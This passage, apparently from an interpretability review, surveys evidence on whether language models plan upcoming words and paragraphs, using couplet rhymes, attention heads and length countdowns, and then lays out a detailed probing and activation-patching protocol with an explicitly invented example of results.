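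This test shows that the words before the rhyme lead up to it, but not when the model starts preparing for it. A model that began using the rhyme only four words before the end could still write "bathed in a golden". In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the effect of steering at the newline. Copying only those heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect on the next word in the four couplets they analysed. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline, but they usually affect word choice only towards the end of the second line.

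### Working backwards from the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding a future word is not enough to show planning, and name Pochinkov's work among the studies that treat it as enough. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although the task needs no plan. Their own definition has two conditions:

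- **Forward planning:** the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes it to write that word or concept.
- **Backward planning:** the same representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to it.

The prompt "The capital of Texas" shows why they want evidence that a representation affects both a later word and the words leading up to it. A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation could stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was, in which case the representation doesn't influence the words in between.

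They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with a task that requires planning only one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an", because "accountant" comes next. All the models were good at choosing "a" where it was right, but only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. The two smallest always wrote "a". A related task showed that the smaller models sometimes had information about the coming word but didn't adjust to it, and wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

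Using features similar to Lindsey's, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for "accountant" were active before models wrote the article. Removing these features made correct answers with "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five corrected many wrong ones. Answers with "a" hardly changed, presumably because "a" is the default. Kim and Lee's intervention on the same choice may only have altered a general preference for "an", whereas these features represent a particular word and also respond to it in other contexts. When Hanna and Ameisen blocked the "accountant" features from acting through other features, most of the effect disappeared. The model therefore seems to get from "accountant" to "an" through an intermediate step, and not just because the two have similar vectors.

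Their results on couplets gave less support for planning. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote a correct rhyme for about 60 per cent of nearly 1,000 first lines. When the researchers weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound, the new rhyme appeared about 40 per cent of the time, which meets their first condition. To test the second condition, they took the words leading up to the rhyme from the steered line and from the original one, and had the steered model finish each. If the words in the steered line had prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after them, but the rates were about the same.

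Instead, they found a mechanism that looks up the rhyme late. The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Near the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line, which supplies the sound. This resembles the account of the double newline in which the model fetches the next topic only when it needs it.

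In a few couplets, the model's activations contained features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night", shortly before the model wrote it. When Hanna and Ameisen added such features to models continuing a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night". They regard this as planning over a few words, and possibly an early form of something that larger models do more reliably.

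Maar and colleagues found that the earlier words in a line prepare for its rhyme in every model they tested, which seems to contradict this. But Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, so the model still had information about which sound to use and could probably end almost any line with a rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which makes it easier to detect a small influence from the earlier words. A model that looks up the sound a few words before the end of the line could pass Maar's test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's. Neither result requires most open models to have chosen a word at the newline.

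### The handover in Gemma 3 27B

Ma and Rui compared probes and patching on the same task in 14 models. For the probes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets, and each model completed the second line itself. Linear probes then predicted the last word of the line from the activations at one token. That word came about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes of the same kind predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

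The probes did much better at the newline, although a rhyme is easier to predict than an ordinary word. To measure how concentrated the information was there, Ma and Rui took the accuracy of a probe at the newline and subtracted that of a probe at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the difference rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. It was also clearly above zero in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, but not in the models from those two families with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

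These results don't require a plan, because at the newline the model may attend to the last word of the first line and so pick up its sound. Ma and Rui also didn't compare the probes with a text-only predictor.

They then swapped activations between couplets. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". The two words mean nearly the same but call for different rhymes, so a swap should change the rhyme without changing the subject. The model wrote 20 continuations for each pair. This table gives the percentage with the new rhyme when they replaced the activations of one token at every layer:

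| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B depended heavily on the newline. Replacing one layer at a time showed that, in the early layers, changing the last word had a strong effect and changing the newline had almost none. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect at the last word dropped sharply and the effect at the newline rose, peaking at 63 per cent at layer 33. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, because the model seems to copy the rhyme to the newline and then read it from there.

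Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. A stricter test passed on only what those heads had read from the last word, and the new rhyme still appeared in 57 per cent of continuations, or 90 per cent of the peak. In a simpler version of the test, replacing one, two or three heads at a time had almost no effect, so testing heads one by one would have missed the mechanism.

In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, changing the last word at any layer changed the rhyme, even at late layers where the newline already contained the old rhyme. These models evidently get the rhyme from the word itself throughout the line. Later tokens make little or no use of the rhyme information in the newline.

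Size alone can't explain which models use the information at the newline. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use it, though it is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B, which does. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect in the smaller Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Both of the open models that use the information are from Google's Gemma family, so the cause may be how Google built or trained them, but neither paper identifies it.

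The experiment used only five pairs of lines. At the best layer, the share of new rhymes ranged from 40 to 90 per cent across pairs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 48 to 78 per cent. The difference from the other models is large enough that this uncertainty hardly matters. Ma and Rui also repeated the experiment with averaged steering vectors and many more lines. When they steered Gemma 3 27B at the newline in layers 30 to 40, the new rhyme appeared 85 to 95 per cent of the time.

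The prompts listed in the paper already include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". This removes the advantage of a matching first word, which complicated the paragraph experiments, but it also means the swaps can't show whether the newline affects how the second line begins.

### Sentences with a set length and last word

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) tested a constraint other than rhyme in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'", which set both the sentence's length and its last word. For targets below 11 words, nearly all the model's sentences had exactly the right length. For 24-word targets, it typically missed by fewer than four words.

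The researchers looked for the activations that determine when the model ends a sentence. They paired prompts that asked for the same last word, such as "telescope", but different lengths, such as 8 and 12 words, and kept only the pairs where the model's first seven words were identical. Then they took the longer sentence up to the seventh word and replaced the activations at the token "-word" in its prompt with those from the shorter prompt. If the model uses the length stored there, its next word should be "telescope".

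Swaps at layers from about 4 to 18 had this effect, and swaps at later layers had almost none. In layer 18, three attention heads read the length from the prompt as the model writes. Their combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

These heads also work when the prompt doesn't state a length. If a text contains two random strings of equal length, the model predicts that a third will be just as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing quotation marks of the first two strings with those from a text with shorter strings. The model then predicted that the third string would end early, at close to the length of the shorter ones. Here, a boundary token stores information about the text before it, and the model retrieves that information from the boundary token when processing later tokens. A double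 newline might similarly store the length of the last paragraph, which would help a model keep its paragraphs roughly equal in length.

But the study concerns only when the model writes a word that the prompt supplies. The prompt also supplies the length, which the model looks up again as it writes. The researchers didn't test whether the earlier words prepare for "telescope", and by keeping only pairs with identical openings, they excluded the cases where the target length had changed those words. The result makes Dong's finding about response length more convincing, because it shows that a model can use length information that a probe finds, but it doesn't extend to the choice of content.

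### What patching can miss and what it can exaggerate

If a swap changes the output, the model can read the information at that place, but the model may still use the information when a swap changes nothing, because another copy may be enough. In Gemma 3 27B, for example, Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the last word of the first line, to the newline, or to both. The model still rhymed and planned well with either one available, but rhymed poorly with neither. Its lines led up to their rhymes most reliably when it had both.

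The newline is therefore not essential even in the model that relies on it most. A researcher might have concluded that the newline hardly mattered after only blocking it, or that the rhyme depended on it after only swapping its activations. The truck paragraph has the same problem, since its later tokens could also get the topic from the prompt or from the paragraph's first words. Researchers can detect such backups by removing the sources separately, then together, and comparing the results.

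A successful swap can also overstate how much the model normally uses the information at the newline. Ma and Rui acknowledge that this information may influence the text only when a researcher puts it there. When Maar and colleagues blocked the newline, Gemma 3 27B's planning was slightly weaker, which suggests that the model does normally use the information, but probably less than a rate of 63 or 67 per cent implies.

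Strong interventions make it harder to judge whether the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for the new rhyme by seven and reversed the old ones at three times their strength. In an experiment on opposites, Lindsey and colleagues had to inject features at six times their usual activation, which they call unnatural. No ordinary text would produce such states, and a model could respond to them through connections it doesn't use when writing normally. Swapping in a complete state from another run avoids the exaggeration, but the swapped state then conflicts with the surrounding text.

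A complete state also carries everything the model has stored at that token, so a swap may change more than the researcher intended. Ma and Rui limited this by using near-synonyms, and they found that putting a blank vector or a state from an unrelated sentence at the last word did not produce the new rhyme. When Jung steered stories towards social events, other kinds of event also became less common.

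### From one rhyming word to a paragraph

When Pochinkov and colleagues moved the double newline into an empty prompt, the later tokens could get the topic only from that newline. In the rhyme experiments, the original first line stayed in the prompt, and 13 of Ma and Rui's 14 models followed it rather than the swapped newline. If double newlines behave like the newlines in those models, swapping a truck state into the kidney text would make little difference, because the model would still get the topic from "kidney disease" in the prompt.

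There are two reasons to expect less planning in a paragraph than in a couplet. First, a couplet has to rhyme, and a model that doesn't plan for the rhyme may produce a line that no rhyming word can finish. An ordinary paragraph can go in many directions and still be good, so planning ahead makes little difference. Second, a paragraph plan would contain much more information. Specifying one of Maar's ten rhyme groups takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the target is a single word about eight tokens away. Specifying a paragraph's points and their order would take far more bits, over a much longer distance.

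The boundary may be more useful to the model in a paragraph than in a rhyme. The sound to be rhymed remains in the text, where the model can retrieve it at any later token. But if the model has inferred an essay's next point from several earlier sentences, no single word contains that point. At later tokens, the model would have to compute it again or retrieve it from wherever it was stored, and the double newline is one likely place.

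Training may matter as much as the task. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary pre-training does little to encourage planning, because the model always continues from correct text written by someone else. If it fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway. When a model learns from its own outputs through reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the words it actually produced. Such models may plan more, but the couplet experiments didn't compare models trained in the two ways. Maar and colleagues found that planning scores were generally higher in instruction-tuned versions of a model than in the base versions, which could reflect better planning or just more consistent attempts to rhyme.

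## How to run the test, step by step

None of the experiments on paragraphs, stories or rhymes tests all four claims on the same text. A researcher with an open model and one graphics processor could test all four in a single study. They would sample the next paragraph many times from each prefix, predict its content from the activations and from the text, and swap boundary states between prefixes to see whether the content changes. The sample sizes suggested below are large enough to detect differences of about four percentage points.

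### Choosing the prefixes

The prompts shouldn't specify what the next paragraph will be about. The same kinds of content still have to recur across prompts, because a probe can't learn a category from one example. One option is to use 2,000 prompts like "Write an article for a local newspaper about a family's weekend", with a different family, town and season each time. The model writes each article, and the researcher cuts it off after a double newline near the middle. If the last paragraph before the cut was about cleaning the house, the next might be about a monster truck show, a grandmother's kidney treatment or a family meal.

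The prompt template from *ParaScopes* would also work without its title and list of topics. Some prefixes will still reveal what comes next, for example with "But Sunday was all about the trucks", and the researcher should remove those prefixes.

Each article should supply only one prefix. Before fitting anything, the researcher divides the prompts into 1,200 for training, 300 for choosing settings (the validation set) and 500 for testing. Nearly identical prompts should go in the same set. Otherwise the probe may do well on a test article only because it was trained on a similar one.

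### Sampling and labelling

The model writes 20 continuations from each prefix at a temperature of 1, stopping at the next double newline. The labels need to apply to any paragraph:

- **Topic:** one of about eight categories chosen in advance, plus "other" and "heading".
- **Claims:** answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the paragraph recommends something or explains a cause.
- **Entities:** whether it names a person, a place or an organisation, and whether the name is new.
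- **Length:** the word count, in three bands.

General questions like these can't capture specific claims, such as the claim that the trucks crushed six cars. The researcher can test for such claims by ranking candidate paragraphs against a predicted embedding.

Headings should stay in the data because removing them would change the distribution the researcher wants to measure. The grading scale in *ParaScopes* has a level for texts with little more than a heading, which helps the researcher identify such texts.

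A language model can assign the labels. It should be given each paragraph without the prefix, so that it doesn't guess the topic from the context, and without the experimental condition. Jung and colleagues ran their annotator three times on 30 stories to test its reliability. For events found in two runs, the labels agreed at 0.83 to 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The runs agreed less about where events began and ended, but here double newlines mark the boundaries. People should also label a few hundred paragraphs, though they may not agree closely. Jung's three human annotators agreed at only 0.55 to 0.59.

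### Estimating the best possible accuracy

All 20 continuations of a prefix share one boundary state, so a probe gives one answer for all of them. It can do no better than always naming the most likely label:

best possible accuracy = average over prefixes of max p(label | prefix)

The share of the most common label among the 20 samples overestimates that label's true probability, because a label can come first partly by chance. If two topics are equally likely, the one that appears more often has an average share of 59 per cent instead of 50.

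Held-out samples avoid this. The researcher sets one continuation aside, finds the commonest label among the other 19, and checks whether it matches. Repeating this for each of the 20 and averaging gives the held-out estimate. It tends to be slightly low, because 19 samples sometimes favour the wrong label. With two possible topics, the average results are:

| True probability of the likelier topic | Share of the commonest label | Held-out estimate |
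|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 50% |
| 60% | 62% | 56% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |

On average, the true value lies between the two estimates, so both are worth reporting. If they are far apart, the study needs more continuations per prefix.

Next, the researcher estimates the best possible accuracy after the first word. For each test prefix, they pick one of the 20 continuations at random, keep only its first word token, and have the model write 20 new continuations from there. They then repeat the same calculation on the new continuations. One first word per prefix is enough for an average over 500 prefixes, because this method picks each word as often as the model would choose it.

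Bigelow and colleagues sampled continuations from every likely token instead, which gives more information about each prefix but takes far more compute. They also weighted each continuation by its probability, but this estimate should count every continuation equally because sampling already produces the likely ones more often.

The researcher should report entropy as well as accuracy, because accuracy can miss some of the first word's influence. Suppose a prefix leads to trucks 80 per cent of the time, and the first word raises this to 95 per cent in half of the cases and lowers it to 65 per cent in the other half. Trucks is still the best guess in both cases, so the best possible accuracy stays at 80 per cent, but the average entropy falls from 0.72 to 0.61 bits.

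### Saving activations and fitting the predictors

The researcher saves the residual stream after every layer at three places: a token about five positions before the boundary, the boundary token, and the first word token. Printing the tokens first shows whether the tokenizer has merged the newline with the punctuation before it, as some do. Jung and colleagues discarded any position where one token contained both the boundary and text after it. They also warn that standard software may return the last layer's output with a final rescaling already applied. The test should leave that layer out anyway, since it mostly contains the next-word prediction.

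Their method of fitting probes is a good one to copy:

1. Rescale each activation using its mean and standard deviation in the training set.
2. Fit a logistic regression for each layer with a penalty of (λ/2) · |w|², where w is the list of weights. The penalty keeps the weights small.
3. Try λ = 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and keep the value that does best on the validation set.
4. Choose the layer on the validation set too, then score the test set once.

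The penalty matters because there are only 1,200 training prefixes, while a single layer of Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers per token. Extra continuations of the same prefix don't add boundary states. Using 6,000 training prefixes with four continuations each would require the same total number of continuations and probably give a better probe. The test prefixes still need about 20 continuations each.

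The text-only predictor gets the same text as the model under study, up to the same character. Jung's text predictors left out the prompt, which was harmless because every story had the same one. Here the prompts differ, so the predictor's input must include them. Sensible candidates are an embedding of the whole prefix, an embedding of its last three sentences, and the activations of a different language model run on the same text. Whichever does best on the validation set becomes the comparison. The model under study can't serve as the text-only predictor, because its predictions would come from the activations being tested.

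For the shuffled-label control, the researcher exchanges labels between articles, keeping each article's 20 labels together, and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. The probe should do no better than a guess based on how common each label is. A higher score would point to a mistake, such as choosing the layer on the test set.

### Patching the boundary state

Patching needs pairs of prefixes that differ in one early detail and lead to different topics. For example, in one version of an article, the father has bought tickets for a monster truck show, and in the other, the grandmother is waiting for kidney test results. The same paragraph about cleaning follows in both versions, and they have the same number of tokens so that the boundary token is at the same position.

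One version supplies the boundary state (the donor) and the other receives it (the recipient). The rest of the recipient's prefix stays in place, so the later tokens can still attend to the kidney test. For each of 50 pairs, the model writes 20 continuations under five conditions:

1. The recipient's prefix with no change.
2. The recipient's own boundary state copied back in. With the same random seed, the output should be identical to the first condition.
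3. The donor's boundary state, at every layer except the last.
4. A boundary state from an unrelated article. This shows how often disruption alone produces the donor's topic.
5. The donor's activations at the words that differ, at every layer. The model then recomputes everything after those words, so it should write what it would have written from the donor's prefix.

The second and fifth conditions check the code.

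The researcher should run all five conditions twice, first letting the model generate the first word and then fixing it to the same neutral word, such as "The". If the donor's state changes the topic only when the model generates the first word, it works through that word. If it changes the topic in both cases, later tokens must be getting the topic from the boundary state.

### Calculating the intervals

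The 20 continuations of a prefix are not independent, so the researcher calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts. The researcher draws 500 test prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's continuations together, and calculates every score and difference on that sample. After repeating this 10,000 times, the researcher takes the middle 95 per cent of the values for each difference as its confidence interval. For patching, the researcher resamples pairs instead of prompts.

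For Ma and Rui's five pairs of lines, resampling the pairs gave an interval 30 points wide, but treating the 100 continuations as independent would have given one about 19 points wide. If pairs of articles varied as much as pairs of lines, 50 pairs would give an interval about 10 points wide.

The comparison between the probe and the text-only predictor needs more prompts. Suppose they choose different topics for 30 per cent of prompts, and on each of those prompts one is 60 points more accurate than the other. With 200 test prompts, the margin of error on the average difference is about 4.5 points, so the test can't distinguish a 4-point difference from zero. With 500 prompts, the margin is about 2.9 points.

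### An invented example

Suppose the test on the newspaper articles gave these results for topic. All the numbers are invented:

| Measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guessing the commonest topic | 30% |
| Text-only predictor | 62% |
| Probe on the boundary state | 66% |
| Best possible at the boundary | 80% |
| Best possible after the first word | 92% |

The prefix largely determines the topic, since someone who knew exactly how the model responds to each prefix would predict the topic correctly 80 per cent of the time. The text-only predictor achieves most of that accuracy. The probe does 4 points better, with an interval from about 1 to 7, so the boundary state provides information that this predictor missed, though a better text-only predictor might close the gap.

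The probe falls 14 points short of the best possible accuracy because it didn't decode some of the content that the prefix determines. A better probe might recover some of that content, or the model may store it elsewhere or compute it later.

Another 12 points depend on the first sampled word, so no probe at the boundary token could have recovered them. The last 8 points depend on words the model samples later in the paragraph.

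In the patching test, suppose the donor's topic appears in 2 per cent of the recipient's continuations with an unrelated state and in 12 per cent with the donor's state. The donor's prefix produces that topic 80 per cent of the time. The patch therefore raises the topic's frequency by 10 percentage points out of a possible 78. The model uses the boundary state only weakly and mostly follows the rest of the prefix.

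So for these articles, the topic is mostly settled before the paragraph begins, but the boundary state contributes only a little to that. Results for claims or entities could be quite different, so each label needs to be measured separately.

### From results to claims

Other patterns of results would support other claims:

| Result | Claim it supports | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
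| The best possible accuracy is close to that of guessing the commonest label | The prefix doesn't determine this content | The labels may be too fine or too noisy |
| The best possible accuracy is high, but the probe does no better than guessing | The content is determined, but this probe can't decode it | The probe may be too weak, or the information may be at other tokens |
| The probe beats guessing but not the text-only predictor | The content is decodable | The probe may only be reading what the prefix says |
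| The probe beats the text-only predictor | The boundary state predicts more than this predictor gets from the text | A stronger text-only predictor might do as well |
| The probe does much better at the boundary than five tokens earlier | The information becomes easier to decode at the boundary | The model may store it in another form earlier |
| The best possible accuracy rises sharply after the first word | The first sampled word settles much of the content | The rise may come from a few prefixes with an obvious fork |
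| Patching works only when the first word is free | The boundary state affects the content through the first word | An effect on later tokens may be too small to detect |
| Patching works with the same first word in every run | Later tokens use the boundary state | The model may rely on it less in normal writing |
| The probe does well but patching has no effect | The content is decodable, with no evidence of use | Later tokens may have another copy |
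| The probe does well on shuffled labels | None | There is an error in the procedure |

Even if a probe predicts a paragraph's content better than the text alone does, the result doesn't show what the model has represented. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to interpret signals about possible futures, gives three explanations for why a decoder can find valid alternatives in a model's activations. The activations may encode facts about the situation, the model may have computed what follows from those facts, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the answer. More than one can be true at once.

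In the truck article, the boundary state might encode only that the father has tickets. A probe could learn that tickets usually lead to a paragraph about an outing, even if the model hadn't yet computed the paragraph's topic. To test this, the researcher could collect prefixes that mention tickets but lead to different topics, perhaps because the show is cancelled in some of them. A probe that only detects tickets would predict an outing every time.

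### Choices that change the answer

Temperature has a large effect on the best possible accuracy. Suppose the first word decides the topic, and at a temperature of 1 the chances are 60 per cent for trucks and 40 per cent for kidneys. At 0.3, they become 79 and 21, so the best possible accuracy rises from 60 to 79 per cent even though the boundary state is the same. A temperature of 1 is the natural choice for the main result because it uses the model's own probabilities. A second run at 0.3 would allow a comparison with *ParaScopes*.

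Some models produce poor text at high temperatures, so a pilot is useful. Jung and colleagues had two of their models write 30 stories each at temperatures of 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. They chose 0.9, where the stories varied a good deal without signs of breaking down. They also limited sampling to the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95 per cent, which removes rare openings and makes the text somewhat more predictable.

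A more specific prompt raises all the scores and leaves less room for differences between them. If the prompt names the next topic, the text-only predictor may be right 98 per cent of the time, and no probe can beat it by more than 2 points. The researcher could run the same articles with three prompts: one that names the topic of each paragraph, one that gives only a theme, and one that gives only the type of document. The difference between the probe and the text-only predictor is most informative when the next topic is hard to predict from the text but the model's continuations still agree with each other.

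Broader labels also make content look more determined. Suppose the paragraph after a given prefix is about trucks 40 per cent of the time, motorbikes 35 per cent and kidney disease 25 per cent. A probe's best possible accuracy is 40 per cent if each topic has its own label, but 75 per cent if trucks and motorbikes both count as "vehicles". The researcher should fix the labels before looking at the results, and report results for at least one broad and one narrow set.

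The most useful layer varies by model. On the validation stories, Jung's probes did best at layer 22 of 64 in OLMo, 20 of 64 in Qwen, 36 of 60 in Gemma and 21 of 40 in Mistral, or between 31 and 60 per cent of the way through the network. The layer-mixing test in *ParaScopes* pointed to layers 60 to 80 per cent of the way through, though it measured the effect on the output of a different model. It is sensible to test every layer and choose the best on the validation set, because the best of 60 layers will look good partly by luck. For the same reason, some of the 50 pairs used for patching should be set aside for choosing the layers.

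It also matters whether the model or a person wrote the prefix, because Yan and colleagues' theory predicts that the activations will be less informative after human text. In both cases, the labels should describe paragraphs the model writes. A person wrote the paragraph that originally followed a human prefix, so the best possible accuracy doesn't apply to it.

### Code, data and cost

Researchers can reuse existing code and data for parts of this test. The ParaScopes project has put its code and a large set of Llama's responses online. The responses would be adequate for training a map like the one in the paper, but the full test needs new continuations because the prompts name topics and the temperature is 0.3. Ma and Rui print their prompt pairs, which are useful for checking that patching code works before using it on paragraphs. The *evalci* library can calculate the intervals.

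*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) describes a public collection of web text that can supply the human-written prefixes. It contains 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots of the web. Many models train on text from the same source, so a model may remember how a page continues, which would make the next paragraph look more determined. Using pages published after the model was trained would avoid this problem.

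*The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) labels part of FineWeb's educational section. It covers 14.9 million documents, split into 95 million chunks, and labels each chunk's main content, tone, key entities and purpose. Chunks average about 107 tokens, close to the length of a paragraph. A researcher could use the labels to find pages where the subject changes from one chunk to the next, or could group some of the 16,790 concepts into a shorter list of topics. The labels describe only the original text, so the model's continuations would need their own.

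The test needs about 60,000 continuations: 40,000 from the prefixes, 10,000 after the first word and 10,000 for patching. At 100 tokens each, they total 6 million tokens. If a small model such as Llama 3.2 3B generates 1,000 tokens a second in batches, this takes under two hours. Gemma 3 27B would take a little over eight hours at an assumed 200 tokens a second. Applying Bigelow and colleagues' full procedure to the 500 test prompts would require about 500 million tokens.

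Labelling the paragraphs may cost more than writing them. With 300 tokens of instructions for each paragraph, the labelling model reads about 24 million tokens. The activations need little storage. At two bytes per number, they take up 0.17 megabytes per token for all 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B and 0.67 for all 62 layers of Gemma 3 27B. If the researcher saves five positions per prefix, to allow for several different first words, the totals are 1.7 gigabytes for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma.

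A pilot with 100 prompts would take about a twentieth of the resources of the full test. It should measure both the best possible accuracy and the accuracy of the text-only predictor. If the two are close, the prompts or labels need to change before the full test is worth running.
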